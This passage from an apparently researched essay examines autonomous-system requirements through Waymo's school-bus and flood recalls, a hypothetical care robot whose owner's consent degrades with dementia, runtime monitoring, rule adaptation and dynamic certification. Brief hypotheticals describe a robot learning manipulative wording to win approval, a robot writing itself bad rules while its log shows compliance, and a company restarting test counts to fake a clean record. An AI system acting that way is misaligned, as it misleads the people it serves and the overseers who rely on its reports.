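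There may have been another fault. Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation, in which a car stops and then changes its plan, doesn't match the videos, because many of them show cars that didn't visibly stop or even slow down. A school official made a similar observation in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo's recall software also included other improvements around school buses, but the company's report doesn't describe the faults they addressed.

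Another car passed a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026) reports a further incident on 25 March, which the NTSB has added to its investigation. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as aiming to find the causes of those later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

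Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA may have counted incidents over 30 or more school weeks after that. If so, there could have been as many incidents after the fix as before it even if the weekly rate fell by 70 per cent. The total would help, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned blog post by a writer who read the filing, reports that the agency marked the total confidential.

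Austin's figures suggest some improvement. The district counted 19 incidents by 20 November, about 1.5 a week, and Blad gives 23 by late January, only four more in nine weeks, although that period included holidays. By these counts, most of Austin's incidents came before the fix, so NHTSA's majority must include later incidents, other cities, or events that no bus camera recorded. The agency also defines incidents broadly, including passing a bus that has only begun to extend its stop arm.

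A lack of citations is reassuring only where someone could have issued them. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a car break the law.

### Was the car ever right?

Waymo told NHTSA that the behaviour "only manifested" with the August release. If so, the update exposed children to a fault that the earlier software did not have.

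Some evidence suggests an older problem. Waymo's engineers were looking into an *increased* rate of passes, so the earlier rate may not have been zero. Atlanta's schools told Blad of nine violations since May 2025, some of which could predate the release. NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were highly likely, based on its dealings with Waymo over the Atlanta incident and the roughly two million miles the cars drove each week. None of this shows that the earlier cars had the same fault, since a car can pass a bus for many reasons.

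A better clue is Waymo's remedy, which stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus. Its wording suggests that the priorities were already in the wrong order before August, and that the old predictor had kept the two aims from conflicting. If so, the specification was never valid for a car that wrongly calculates that it is blocking a loading bus, but that case went untested until the release made the mistake common.

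Koopman thinks the answer is bad for Waymo whether the fault was old or new. If it was old, the company either didn't know about it or didn't act until the public complained. If it was new, the millions of miles the cars had driven safely were weak evidence about the software now driving them. He is right about behaviour that has changed, but the old miles can still support claims about parts of the system that the release left alone. It is hard to know which parts those are, since the feature for priority vehicles must have looked like one of them.

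The dispute was also about R. The district wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo compared them with human drivers, and its safety board looked at how often people pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall. Its chief safety officer, quoted by Blad, said the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that he was confident they did better than people. That is a low standard, since school transport directors estimate that human drivers pass stopped buses illegally about 42 million times a year in the United States.

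Koopman uses Austin's figures to reach the opposite conclusion. He divides 24 violations by a local fleet of 200 Waymo cars to get 12 per cent, and estimates about 1 per cent for human drivers. But robotaxis drive much more than private cars. Two million miles a week across the roughly 2,000 vehicles in NHTSA's first estimate is 1,000 miles each, perhaps four times what a private car covers. Adjusting for distance would cut his twelvefold gap to about threefold, which still doesn't support Waymo's claim.

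He also cites a police figure that about 98 per cent of people ticketed for passing a bus didn't get another ticket that semester, and takes this as a sign that people learn. But if only 1 per cent of drivers get a ticket in a semester, nearly all of them wouldn't get a second even if they had learned nothing.

An average also seems the wrong standard for this case. Koopman proposes that a robotaxi should behave at least as safely as a careful, competent human driver would *in the same situation*. Stopping for a bus with flashing lights is easy for such a driver, so a good record elsewhere wouldn't excuse a car that fails to do it. If the cars prevent many deaths on ordinary roads, that is a reason to keep them in service even if they handle a few rare situations badly. It is not a reason to keep them near school buses, because Waymo could have withdrawn them during the hours when school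 buses run and operated them for the rest of the day.

### Water on the road

After a different failure, Waymo did restrict where its cars could go. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping, and that entering it could cause a loss of control.

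The recall covered 3,791 driving systems. On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy that narrowed the conditions in which the cars could operate. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May.

The specification was invalid for floods from the beginning, not because the surroundings changed, since roads flooded long before there were driverless cars. The recall covers systems going back to March 2022, which suggests that the software had never responded adequately to deep water on a fast road. Better perception wouldn't have been enough, because the car did detect the water. In four years of driving, no earlier incident had led Waymo to recall the software for this problem.

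The interim remedy changes where the car drives so that the missing assumption, "there is no deep water on this road", is true more often. It also adds the assumption that weather data and maps can identify the roads at risk. If a burst water main flooded a road in dry weather, both assumptions would be false.

A later recall concerned cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software. The surroundings had changed, since a lane that was open when it was mapped had closed. But lane closures are routine, so a specification that relied on the map had a gap from the start. Designers who blame every unhandled event on a change in the world overlook such gaps in their own specifications.

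In both cases, Waymo limited its service while it worked on the software, which it had refused to do for the school buses. Avoiding flood-prone roads in bad weather presumably costs much less than shutting down for eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. But Waymo had cheaper options than a shutdown. Koopman suggests avoiding scheduled bus stops near their scheduled times, or treating every stopped school bus as one that is loading.

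Some assumptions are true at first and later become false. A robot's camera may cover the whole bedroom floor when it is first set up, but a new bed with a deep frame may later hide the strip beside the wall. Replaying old recordings through the detector would not reveal the problem, because they predate the bed.

### When people adapt to the machine

People are part of the surroundings, and unlike a flood they may respond to the machine itself. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, uses game theory to argue that pedestrians will take advantage of cautious cars. Someone who wants to cross weighs the time saved, *B*, against the chance *p* of being hit times the harm *C*, and steps out if

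*pC* < *B*

A car that reliably stops makes *p* smaller, so more people step out in front of it, which slows it down. More people stepping out could also cancel some or all of the safety benefit. If a car halves the chance of hitting each person who steps out, but twice as many people step out, it hits as many people as before.

This model assumes that pedestrians know how the car will behave. In the field study *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), a driver hid inside a costume that looked like a car seat, and 67 people met the apparently empty car at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. They generally dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. This is some evidence against an immediate change in behaviour, but it is little evidence about the longer run, because people would need to meet such cars repeatedly to learn that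 they can safely step in front of one.

The school bus case offers a few more weak hints. According to Blad, Atlanta's school district told its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop, so here, at least, an institution asked people to adapt by being more careful. In the January incident, a driver followed the Waymo car past the bus. That driver may have taken the car's movement as a sign that it was safe to go, but four other drivers had already passed the bus without that example.

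Whether people become bolder or more careful around a machine probably depends on what they have seen it do. Pedestrians are more willing to step out in front of a car that always yields, and bus drivers learn to watch a car known for ignoring stop arms. Data from the first month on the road may therefore not reflect how people behave in the third year.

At home, the adaptation could be harder to notice. A daughter who trusts the robot to spot falls may visit her mother less often, and those visits may have been the only way anyone would notice if her mother stopped eating. The assumption that somebody looks in every day was true before the robot arrived, but would stop being true because the robot performed well.

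### When people want something else

People's needs can change even when the software and surroundings stay the same. Van de Poel, who described the values hierarchy, has also set out a taxonomy of *value change*. Three of the kinds he distinguishes would require different work on the robot.

Sometimes a **new value** appears. Engineers built machines for centuries before many people thought designs should serve environmental sustainability. Van de Poel also allows for an existing value becoming newly relevant to a technology. Companionship may not have been among the requirements for a robot that fetches pasta, but it would belong there if the daughter began to visit less. The developers would then need new proxies and rules, and perhaps new capabilities.

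In a **new ranking**, people keep the same values but give them different weights. Suppose the woman lies on the bathroom floor for two hours because she had banned the camera from the room, and afterwards she allows the camera in. She still cares about privacy, but in the bathroom she now ranks safety above it. The developers may only have to reorder two rules the robot already has.

With a **new reading** of an old value, people use the same word and give it the same importance, but mean something different by it. At first the woman might think of privacy as secrecy, so the robot deletes every image. Later she wants to show her doctor how she fell, but the images are gone. Privacy now means control over her own information to her, and the robot denies her that control by deleting everything. This kind of change is the easiest to overlook because the record card still lists "privacy", the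 robot still follows every rule under it, and she would give the same answer as last year if a survey asked how much she values privacy.

Van de Poel and Olya Kudina suggest that technology itself might produce such changes because people use values to deal with moral problems, and a new technology can raise problems that existing values, as people understand them, don't handle well. For example, a camera that keeps video, rather than only spotting falls, makes people ask who owns the recording and what they wanted privacy for.

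A changed requirement is often hard to distinguish from one that was wrong to begin with. If the woman says after a month that she can't bear the robot talking at mealtimes, she may have changed her mind, or the interviewer may never have asked. The developers have to change her robot in both cases. But if the interviewer never asked, every home with the same requirement probably has the same problem, whereas a change of mind may concern only her. Asking her the same questions before and after the month would help distinguish the two, though a different answer could also mean that she now understands the question better.

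The same software can also be subject to different laws in different places. Every American state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median, but Blad explains that the rules vary for four-lane roads and roads with medians. A car that crosses a state line may therefore face a new R. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varied by location, and why.

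### When yes stops meaning yes

ALMI's developers use assent as their proxy for autonomy. This may work reasonably well for a person with mild impairments. When the robot asks whether it should call for help, she understands the question and usually gives the answer she wants. If her dementia advances, she may start agreeing with whatever the robot asks, because a yes ends the conversation or because she has lost track of the question.

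Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that early on she says yes 95 per cent of the time when she wants a call and 10 per cent of the time when she doesn't. If she wants a call on half the occasions when the robot asks, a yes means that she wants one with probability

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90

Two years later she says yes 90 per cent of the time when she wants a call, and 75 per cent of the time when she doesn't. The probability is now

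0.90 / (0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 0.55

which is hardly better than not asking her. The speech recogniser is as accurate as ever, and nobody has edited a rule. The robot's log even appears to show an improvement, because she now says yes to about 83 per cent of its questions instead of 53 per cent. A company that tracked assent as a measure of satisfaction could congratulate itself on the trend.

English law sets out more carefully what the proxy leaves out. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions. Someone lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it up, or communicate their choice. ALMI's measure detects only whether she communicates a choice. When she was well, a spoken answer was enough because people could assume that she understood, remembered and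 weighed the information. As she loses those abilities, a spoken answer is no longer evidence that she has them.

If a woman's dementia was already advanced when the robot arrived, her assent was never a valid proxy for her autonomy, even if assent had worked well in trials with other people. The proxy can also fail for part of the day, because many people with dementia are more confused in the evening. The same person's yes might express a real decision in the morning but very little at night.

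The robot should still listen, though. A "no" from someone who can't weigh the risks of a head injury may be weak evidence of a considered refusal, but it can still be good evidence that she is frightened or in pain, or that she doesn't want a machine bending over her.

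## Revising requirements while the system is in use

If a woman's yes stops reflecting what she wants, her home robot could report that her answers have become unreliable, stop relying on them and switch to a fallback that people had approved, or write itself a new rule about when to call for help. Each option needs more justification than the one before, because a mistake does more harm. A mistaken report wastes a nurse's afternoon, while switching to the fallback by mistake deprives the woman of help she wanted. If the robot writes itself a bad rule, it may do the wrong thing for months while its log shows that it followed every rule.

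### Detecting a failed assumption

Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed *requirements monitoring* in 1995. They suggested adding code to a running system to gather evidence of whether it was meeting its requirements, and to warn people when its surroundings were no longer what its designers had planned for. Torres and Astudillo connect the idea to Zave and Jackson's condition that the domain assumptions (K) and the specification (S) together entail the requirements (R). If the domain assumptions change and nobody updates them, the system can violate its requirements without anyone noticing.

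Engineers can also monitor assumptions, for example by requiring that an assumption fail no more than 2 per cent of the time in any month. Ali, Dalpiaz and colleagues also monitor assumptions that one action will achieve another, such as that a woman who gets a lunch reminder will eat lunch. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*, start from how often adverse conditions stop a system from meeting a requirement, which suggests a way to set a threshold. If 90 per cent of falls must lead to a conversation with someone who can help, and the robot detects 95 per cent of falls, then people must answer at least about 95 per cent of its calls (0.90/0.95).

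The assumption that the woman's yes reflects a choice is harder to monitor, because the robot can't observe choices. But it can ask about small things twice, in opposite ways, such as whether she would like the curtains open and, a few minutes later, whether she would like them closed. If she says yes to both and hasn't changed her mind, one of her answers didn't reflect what she wanted. Because this amounts to a test of her mind, she or her family should agree to it beforehand.

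The invented figures for her decline show how well this could work. Her chance of contradicting herself on a pair is the chance of a yes to something she wants times the chance of a yes to something she doesn't. That is about 10 per cent while she is well (0.95 × 0.10) and 68 per cent two years later (0.90 × 0.75). Suppose that partway through her decline she says yes to 95 per cent of what she wants and 40 per cent of what she doesn't, which gives 38 per cent. The robot asks ten pairs of questions a month and raises an alarm if she contradicts herself often enough. If her answers are independent, the monthly chances of a mistake are:

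| Contradictions that trigger an alarm | False alarm while she is well | Decline missed partway | Decline missed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 24% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 or more | 6% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 4 or more | 1% | 43% | 2% |
| 5 or more | 0.1% | 68% | 7% |

With a lower threshold, the robot detects her decline earlier but raises more false alarms. With a threshold of three, it has about an even chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year while she is well. With a threshold of four, that chance is about 12 per cent, but the robot is more likely to miss the early decline. It checks again each month, so it would miss the decline three months in a row only about 8 per cent of the time. Asking more questions would reduce both kinds of mistake but would also annoy her.

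The best threshold depends on what the alarm does. If it only prompts the nurse to talk with her, three seems reasonable. If it makes the robot stop accepting her answers, a false alarm deprives a competent woman of her say, and a threshold of four or five would be easier to defend. The same monitor could use one threshold for reporting and a higher one for acting.

Monitors also rely on assumptions, including that the speech recogniser still works. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) describes monitors that use a model of the system and can check whether observations fit it. If the woman lives alone and the robot hears a yes from the kitchen while its camera shows her in bed, either a sensor is wrong or someone else is answering. Other failures produce no observation, such as a fall behind the new bed. The robot could compare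 how much floor it sees now with how much it saw at installation, but only if an engineer had anticipated that furniture might block its view.

### Restricting what the robot does

Once the robot has detected a problem, it may need to act before anyone can investigate. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), which deals with groups of software agents, divides changes to a set of norms into relaxation, strengthening and other alterations. A robot that restricts itself strengthens its norms, so they permit less than before.

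Strengthening requirements is easier to justify because taking away one of a robot's options can't make it break a ban. If engineers have shown that the robot never enters the bathroom uninvited, that remains true when it also stops entering the bedroom. But taking away an option can make the robot fail in a duty. If it stopped using the phone, it would obey every ban on calling but couldn't call for help for the woman on the floor.

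It can also be hard to tell whether a change is a restriction. The robot does less than before if it stops acting on the woman's yes, but if it stops honouring her no, it may call for help after she has refused, which is a relaxation even though it may look equally cautious. An engineer who allowed the robot to "stop relying on her answers when in doubt" would permit both changes without noticing that one was a relaxation.

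It therefore seems best for people to choose the fallback in advance. In *Run-time Resolution of Uncertainty*, Welsh, Sawyer and Bencomo use *claims* to mean assumptions that designers can't verify with confidence. The system monitors these claims and, if one proves false, automatically selects another way to meet the same goal. The home robot might normally ask the woman whether to call for help, relying on the claim that her answers reflect her wishes. If monitoring showed that they didn't, the robot would connect her to the night nurse, who would talk to her and decide whether to call for help. People would already have examined this fallback, although the robot would choose when to use it.

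A person should also decide when the restriction ends. If the robot restored its normal behaviour whenever the count fell, it could treat a woman who is clear in the mornings and confused in the evenings differently from one week to the next. But if nobody reviewed the restriction, one false alarm could permanently take away her say, so the nurse should check within a day or two.

### Changing the rules

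*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating people's ethical preferences as requirements that a system gathers while it runs and revises as their norms become clear. Designers would specify how the system learns preferences, detects conflicts and incorporates feedback, rather than fixing its behaviour in advance. The system would negotiate trade-offs between the people affected, within legal and safety limits that it couldn't change.

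Autili and colleagues use a drone that monitors the environment as an illustration. It must always obey aviation rules, but how much it may disturb wildlife could depend on the season, and how much detail it records could depend on whether people live nearby. They tested nothing and acknowledge that they don't offer a concrete solution.

*Norm-aware workflow adaptation*, proposed by Partis and colleagues, has a similar aim. Calinescu and colleagues cite it in calling for agents that perceive signals about the norms around them and update their behaviour in response. They report no test of it and list this kind of adaptation among the field's open challenges. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, Olson and Salas-Damian (2025) present a way for an AI system to plan around changing human norms, and they describe this method as providing adaptive guard rails.

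A system in which people make the changes has been tested more. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, experts revise the SLEEC rules and can load the new version while the robot is running. The researchers gave the software 750 random combinations of conditions, and it chose the expected response every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. A small wheeled robot sent the software simulated conditions instead of ones it had perceived. The researchers also tried one of the nine rules on a humanoid robot, but that prototype didn't yet support time limits.

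These tests show that the software applies its existing rules, but they didn't include changing a rule during a task. If a new version of R3′, the rule about falls, arrives 40 seconds after the woman has refused a call, somebody must already have decided whether the remaining 20 seconds of the ban still apply. The researchers say that a robot should be in a stable state before its behaviour changes. That would help here, as long as the software doesn't classify the situation as stable while the woman is on the floor.

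### Why a robot might adapt to a household

One argument for adaptation is that designers can't know every household's norms in advance. One family may find it rude for a robot to speak during dinner, while another may enjoy the company. Calinescu and colleagues point out that people adapt to such differences seamlessly. A good carer soon learns which doors to knock on and which subjects to avoid. A robot that never learned these things would keep offending people even when it followed its rules.

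Somebody must therefore be able to change the rules after the robot is installed, but it doesn't have to be the robot. The woman or the nurse could change a setting instead. The best reason to involve the robot is that a household may have hundreds of small customs, and few people would list them all or even be aware of them all.

The comparison with a carer also supports limits on which requirements can be revised. A carer who learns that a family dislikes fuss will still call an ambulance for a stroke, and she may lose her job if she doesn't. She adapts within professional rules that neither she nor the family can rewrite. She also understands why a custom exists, so she can usually tell when it doesn't apply.

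A robot that changes its rules may lose guarantees that engineers checked before deployment. For example, adding one rule to a robot that has 40 creates 40 new pairs and 780 new groups of three in which something could go wrong. A computer can repeat the check, but people have to resolve any problems it finds.

Even a harmless custom can cause trouble if nobody has considered how it interacts with a sensible rule. Suppose the robot learns not to speak after 10 p.m. because the woman keeps shushing it. When she falls at three in the morning, the robot doesn't ask whether she is okay, so it has no sign that she is responsive. R3′ then requires it to call an ambulance, which she would have refused.

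When a robot learns from the people around it, they can also manipulate it. A daughter who gives it instructions every evening could gradually teach it to report everything her mother does. A relative who was stealing from the mother could teach it not to record his visits. Autili and colleagues ask how a system could learn from feedback without enabling manipulation, and how it should account for people who can't take part, but they leave both questions open.

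*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests part of an answer. Its design separates observing a violation from judging what kind of disobedience it is. It logs some disobedience as a sign that a rule may need reform, and excludes trolls from the reform process. A home robot could similarly log each time the woman overrides a rule, as evidence for the next review, and disregard a visitor who is teasing it. But a dishonest relative may behave just like a considerate one, so sorting people by their behaviour wouldn't reliably exclude him.

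The robot may also mistake an exception for a new norm. Tzeng and Dignum note that people who compromise in the short term tend to return to their values later. Suppose the woman normally sends the robot out of her bedroom at night, but one night she asks it to stay. Before that night, the robot assigns a 2 per cent probability to her preference having changed. If it has changed, she would ask the robot to stay on 90 per cent of nights, and if not, on 10 per cent. The probability of a change rises to about 16 per cent after one request, 62 per cent after requests on two nights in a row, and 94 per cent after three.

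This calculation treats the nights as independent. If she has flu and wants company until she recovers, the second and third requests follow from the first and add almost no evidence, so the probability never rises above 16 per cent. The robot would do better to ask her than to rely only on counting requests, which would lead it to conclude that she now wanted it there every night.

### Adjusting within bounds

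A compromise lets the robot make small adjustments within limits and requires a person to authorise anything beyond them. This can preserve the guarantees if engineers check the whole permitted range in advance, rather than a single setting.

The ban on calling after a refusal is a good example. When the smoke alarm follows the fall, a ban shorter than two minutes can never clash with the duty to call. The robot could therefore vary the ban between 30 and 90 seconds, perhaps because she needs longer to get up, without a new check for this problem. (If the alarm goes off before the fall, it still has to override the ban.)

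Limits on how far a robot may adjust a setting should apply to the total change since people last approved that setting. Otherwise, a robot allowed to move a lunch reminder by five minutes each week could delay it by an hour in 12 weeks.

*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) connects SLEEC rules to programming in which behaviour depends on context. A robot built this way could follow one set of rules at dinner and another at night. If people had written and checked both sets, the robot would only have to recognise which applied.

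For larger changes, a reasonable principle is that the people who would bear the cost should have to agree. In the home, that might work like this:

| Change | Who could authorise it |
|---|---|
| Speak more quietly, or give a reminder up to 15 minutes later | The robot, which then tells the woman |
| Stop reporting stumbles to her daughter | The woman, as long as she can weigh the risk |
| Start filming visitors | The woman and each visitor, where the law allows it |
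| Ban calls for three minutes after a refusal | The woman, once the manufacturer has checked for conflicts |
| Let a refusal override the smoke alarm | Nobody in the home, because a fire also endangers the neighbours |

Setting up the robot doesn't give the daughter the right to authorise any of these changes. She could ask for more reports, but her mother would have to agree. If her mother could no longer decide, someone with legal authority to decide for her would have to agree instead. A regulator may also have to approve some changes, whatever the household wants.

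People should be able to see what a change would do before they agree to it. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) describes an agent whose human controller sets how strictly it follows norms and can later choose a riskier mode, for example during an urgent rescue. The prototype simulates the agent's plans in each mode so that policy makers can spot unwanted consequences. The home robot could do something similar by replaying last month's log under the proposed rule. The woman would learn much more from "Your daughter wouldn't have heard about four stumbles and one fall" than from the wording of the rule.

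### Why asking a person can fail

All of this depends on someone giving a good answer. An unconscious woman can't answer, and a daughter may not wake up. Someone who does answer may have a poor view of the situation and can be wrong even about a simple fact, as the remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin.

People also get used to approving requests. If the robot makes 100 requests and 99 of them should be approved, a person who approves them all will have an excellent record, with 99 per cent of her answers correct, but will miss the one she should have refused. The company could test for this by occasionally including a request that she ought to refuse, but that would make the questions more tiresome, and the company would have to make sure that the robot never acted on a test request she approved.

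The wording of a question can also influence the answer. "Shall I stop bothering your daughter about little stumbles?" would probably get more agreement than "Shall I stop telling your daughter when you stumble?" A robot rewarded for hearing yes could learn to use wording like the first, so people should write the questions for important changes. The robot should ask each of these questions at a calm time of day and again a week later.

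Designers still have to decide what happens when nobody replies. A request to relax a rule should lapse, because nobody has approved it. A restriction should normally stay in place while the robot tries to reach someone else, since the problem that caused it may still be there. But if the restriction stops the robot from getting help for someone on the floor, waiting for a reply could be the most dangerous choice. People therefore need to have approved another way to get help before the robot is left alone with that person.

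## Approving a system that keeps changing

A household can agree to changes in its own robot, but somebody has to judge on the public's behalf whether a delivery robot is safe for everyone else on the pavement. The traditional method is certification, in which an overseer tests a machine against a fixed list of requirements and then approves it. Rueß wrote in 2022 that current safety engineering couldn't support certifying embodied systems, because it dealt with predictable machines in well-defined surroundings.

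*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes *dynamic certification*, in which an overseer approves pairs of a use and a context, rather than the robot as such, and keeps revising the list. One pair might be carrying parcels of up to 5 kg (the use) and old-town pavements on dry weekdays between nine and four (the context). The pairs record what an overseer allows a machine to do in each context, unlike an operational design domain (ODD), which states where a developer designed it to work. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the process as one that "terminates yet starts again", and adds that it should also produce a list of hazards and revised requirements.

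The model for staged approval is how the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. It first allows a drug for limited uses under close oversight, and allows more as studies show that the drug is safe and works. Bakirtzis and colleagues call this an "existence proof" that staged approval can work. Drug approval is a good precedent for approving a system in stages, but a weaker one for approving a system that keeps changing, because a drug's chemistry stays the same while a robot's software may be updated several times in six months.

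### From a blueprint to the street

In their later work on embodied AI, Bakirtzis and colleagues take an imagined delivery robot through the process. The process begins with a formal model, a draft blueprint of the robot's body and of how it should behave in different situations. At this point designers can find requirements that clash, such as a demand for fast deliveries and a ban on speeding through crowds. The 2022 paper divides the blueprint into the robot's modules, the contexts in which it should succeed, the behaviour that counts as success in each, and the variations it should tolerate. Designers can change any of these cheaply because nobody has built anything yet.

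Engineers do early testing in simulators with realistic physics. They check that the modules work together as intended and correct the blueprint as they learn more.

Transitional testing moves the robot to a purpose-built test town or a secluded part of a real city. Testers set up situations in which they expect it to fail, so that they can find the conditions under which it stops performing well. An ordinary acceptance test, by contrast, checks whether a machine meets a benchmark.

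In confirmatory testing, the robot works on real streets under close monitoring, within the uses and contexts the overseer approved. The overseer wants to know how reliable the robot is and whether its criteria for success match other people's. For example, a robot could reach every door on time without malfunctioning, but do so by following close behind slow walkers.

Bakirtzis and colleagues want clear thresholds for widening or restricting permission, but they don't set any for the delivery robot. The evidence might look like this:

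| Stage | Evidence for going further | Evidence for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Some design can meet all the requirements | Two requirements clash in a crowd |
| Early-stage testing | The robot gives way across the expected range of crowds and weather | It gets stuck at one type of junction |
| Transitional testing | Testers know where failures begin, and the proposed streets are well inside that limit | It fails where the model predicted success |
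| Confirmatory testing | Failures and complaints stay below limits that the overseer set beforehand | A serious failure, a new hazard, or objections to behaviour the designers intended |

Withholding approval in the first three stages keeps the robot off public streets, while in the last stage it takes away streets, hours or uses that the robot already has. The robot can also move back to an earlier stage. If it starts to fail near a new tram line, for example, the overseer could withdraw approval for that street while engineers add trams to the simulator.

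### The case for revising permission

The argument for dynamic certification goes roughly like this:

1. How safely a robot performs depends on what it is doing and where.
2. Robots and their surroundings change after approval.
3. Evidence from one use and context also tells overseers something about nearby ones.
4. So overseers should approve particular uses in particular contexts, and revise those approvals as evidence comes in.

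The claims about context and change are well supported. A fall detector trained in one set of homes can misread a fall on plush carpet, and a software release led cars to drive past stopped school buses. But these claims alone justify only narrow approvals that overseers can withdraw. To widen an approval, overseers also need evidence from one use to apply to similar uses, so that a hundred good days on one street count as evidence about the next street.

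The more a robot's performance depends on its context, the less its record in one context helps predict its performance in another.

### What makes a use "nearby"

Distance on a map is a poor guide to whether an approval still holds, and so is the number of conditions that change. Suppose an overseer has approved a delivery robot for one pavement by day. Using the same pavement at night changes a single entry in the robot's operational design domain (ODD), but it could leave the camera nearly useless. Moving to a similar pavement in another town changes hundreds of details that may not matter. A small visible difference can also reverse what the machine should do. For example, a car may often overtake a stopped city bus, but it must wait for a school bus with its stop arm out.

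It seems better to call two contexts nearby when the same domain assumptions are true in both and the same things go wrong about equally often. The 2022 paper has an example that makes this measurable. A delivery drone must stay connected to a wireless network, and if it loses the connection it lands where it is. That is dangerous if a delivery robot is underneath. Let *p*₁ be the chance of losing the connection and *p*₂ the chance of getting it back. The requirement, in temporal logic, is

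¬Crash U Goal

which means that the drone doesn't crash before it reaches its goal.

Designers know little about *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the start, so they might assume the two are equal. Under that assumption, the model gives the drone at least about a 93 per cent chance of completing its mission. If later tests show that the chances differ, the designers recalculate with separate values. The overseer could then approve the drone wherever *p*₁ is at most 0.15. Suburbs may meet that limit, but cities may not, because concrete buildings can block too much of the signal. The company could fit a better radio, or the city could add signal towers. Safe landing places on roofs would make *p*₁ and *p*₂ irrelevant, although the drone might then wait there so long that its battery became the problem.

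By this measure, two places are nearby if the drone keeps its connection equally well in both, however different they look. But this works only if the model includes everything that matters. In this model, "crash" means landing on the delivery robot, so a drone that came down on a pedestrian wouldn't count as crashing. Bakirtzis and colleagues simplified the example on purpose, but a real overseer would have the same problem with anything its own model left out.

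More evidence from the old context can't remove this doubt. Suppose the delivery robot makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with pedestrians by day. The overseer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the robot will do equally well at night, and a 10 per cent chance that darkness will raise the rate to 1 in 20. The expected rate at night is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

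or about 1 in 170, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that night isn't nearby. A million more daytime encounters would hardly change the figure. But if the robot gets through 60 supervised encounters at night without a mistake, the chance that darkness is a serious problem falls from 10 per cent to about half of 1 per cent, and the expected rate falls to about 1 in 790.

So an overseer should treat nearness as a prediction and test it on a small scale before widening the permission. The 10 per cent figure is a guess, but a regulator would also be guessing if it widened the permission without any tests at night.

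Evidence from one setting can also apply to another but not the other way round. A robot that copes with a crowded pavement will usually cope with an empty one, unless it has learned to cross the road when the people around it do.

### Three thousand clean encounters

Rare failures are hard to rule out even within a single context. Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* at each encounter, and the encounters are independent. It gets through *n* of them without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the failure rates that would make such a clean record surprising, set

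(1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) < ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the condition becomes

*p* > 3/*n*

If a machine completes *n* encounters without a failure, we can rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 encounters without a failure, an overseer can say that the machine probably fails no more than once in 1,000.

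A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be good enough. If Waymo's cars meet 3,000 school buses a week, that rate would mean three illegal passes every week. To support a rate of 1 in a million, the cars would need three million encounters without an illegal pass, which would take about 19 years at that pace.

A single failure raises the number of encounters needed for the 1 in 1,000 claim from 3,000 to about 4,700, and two failures raise it to 6,300. Even a machine with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 encounters, and so of failing the test.

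The count is also weaker evidence if the encounters resemble each other. If a car passes the same 30 bus stops 100 times each, and its success depends mainly on the layout of the stop, it has had closer to 30 independent tests than 3,000. Thirty tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10.

A company could also get a clean record by repeating the test until its cars pass. Suppose the cars fail once in every 1,000 encounters on average. They have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. But if the company restarts the count after each failure, with a patch that doesn't make the cars any safer, it has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. An overseer would have to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

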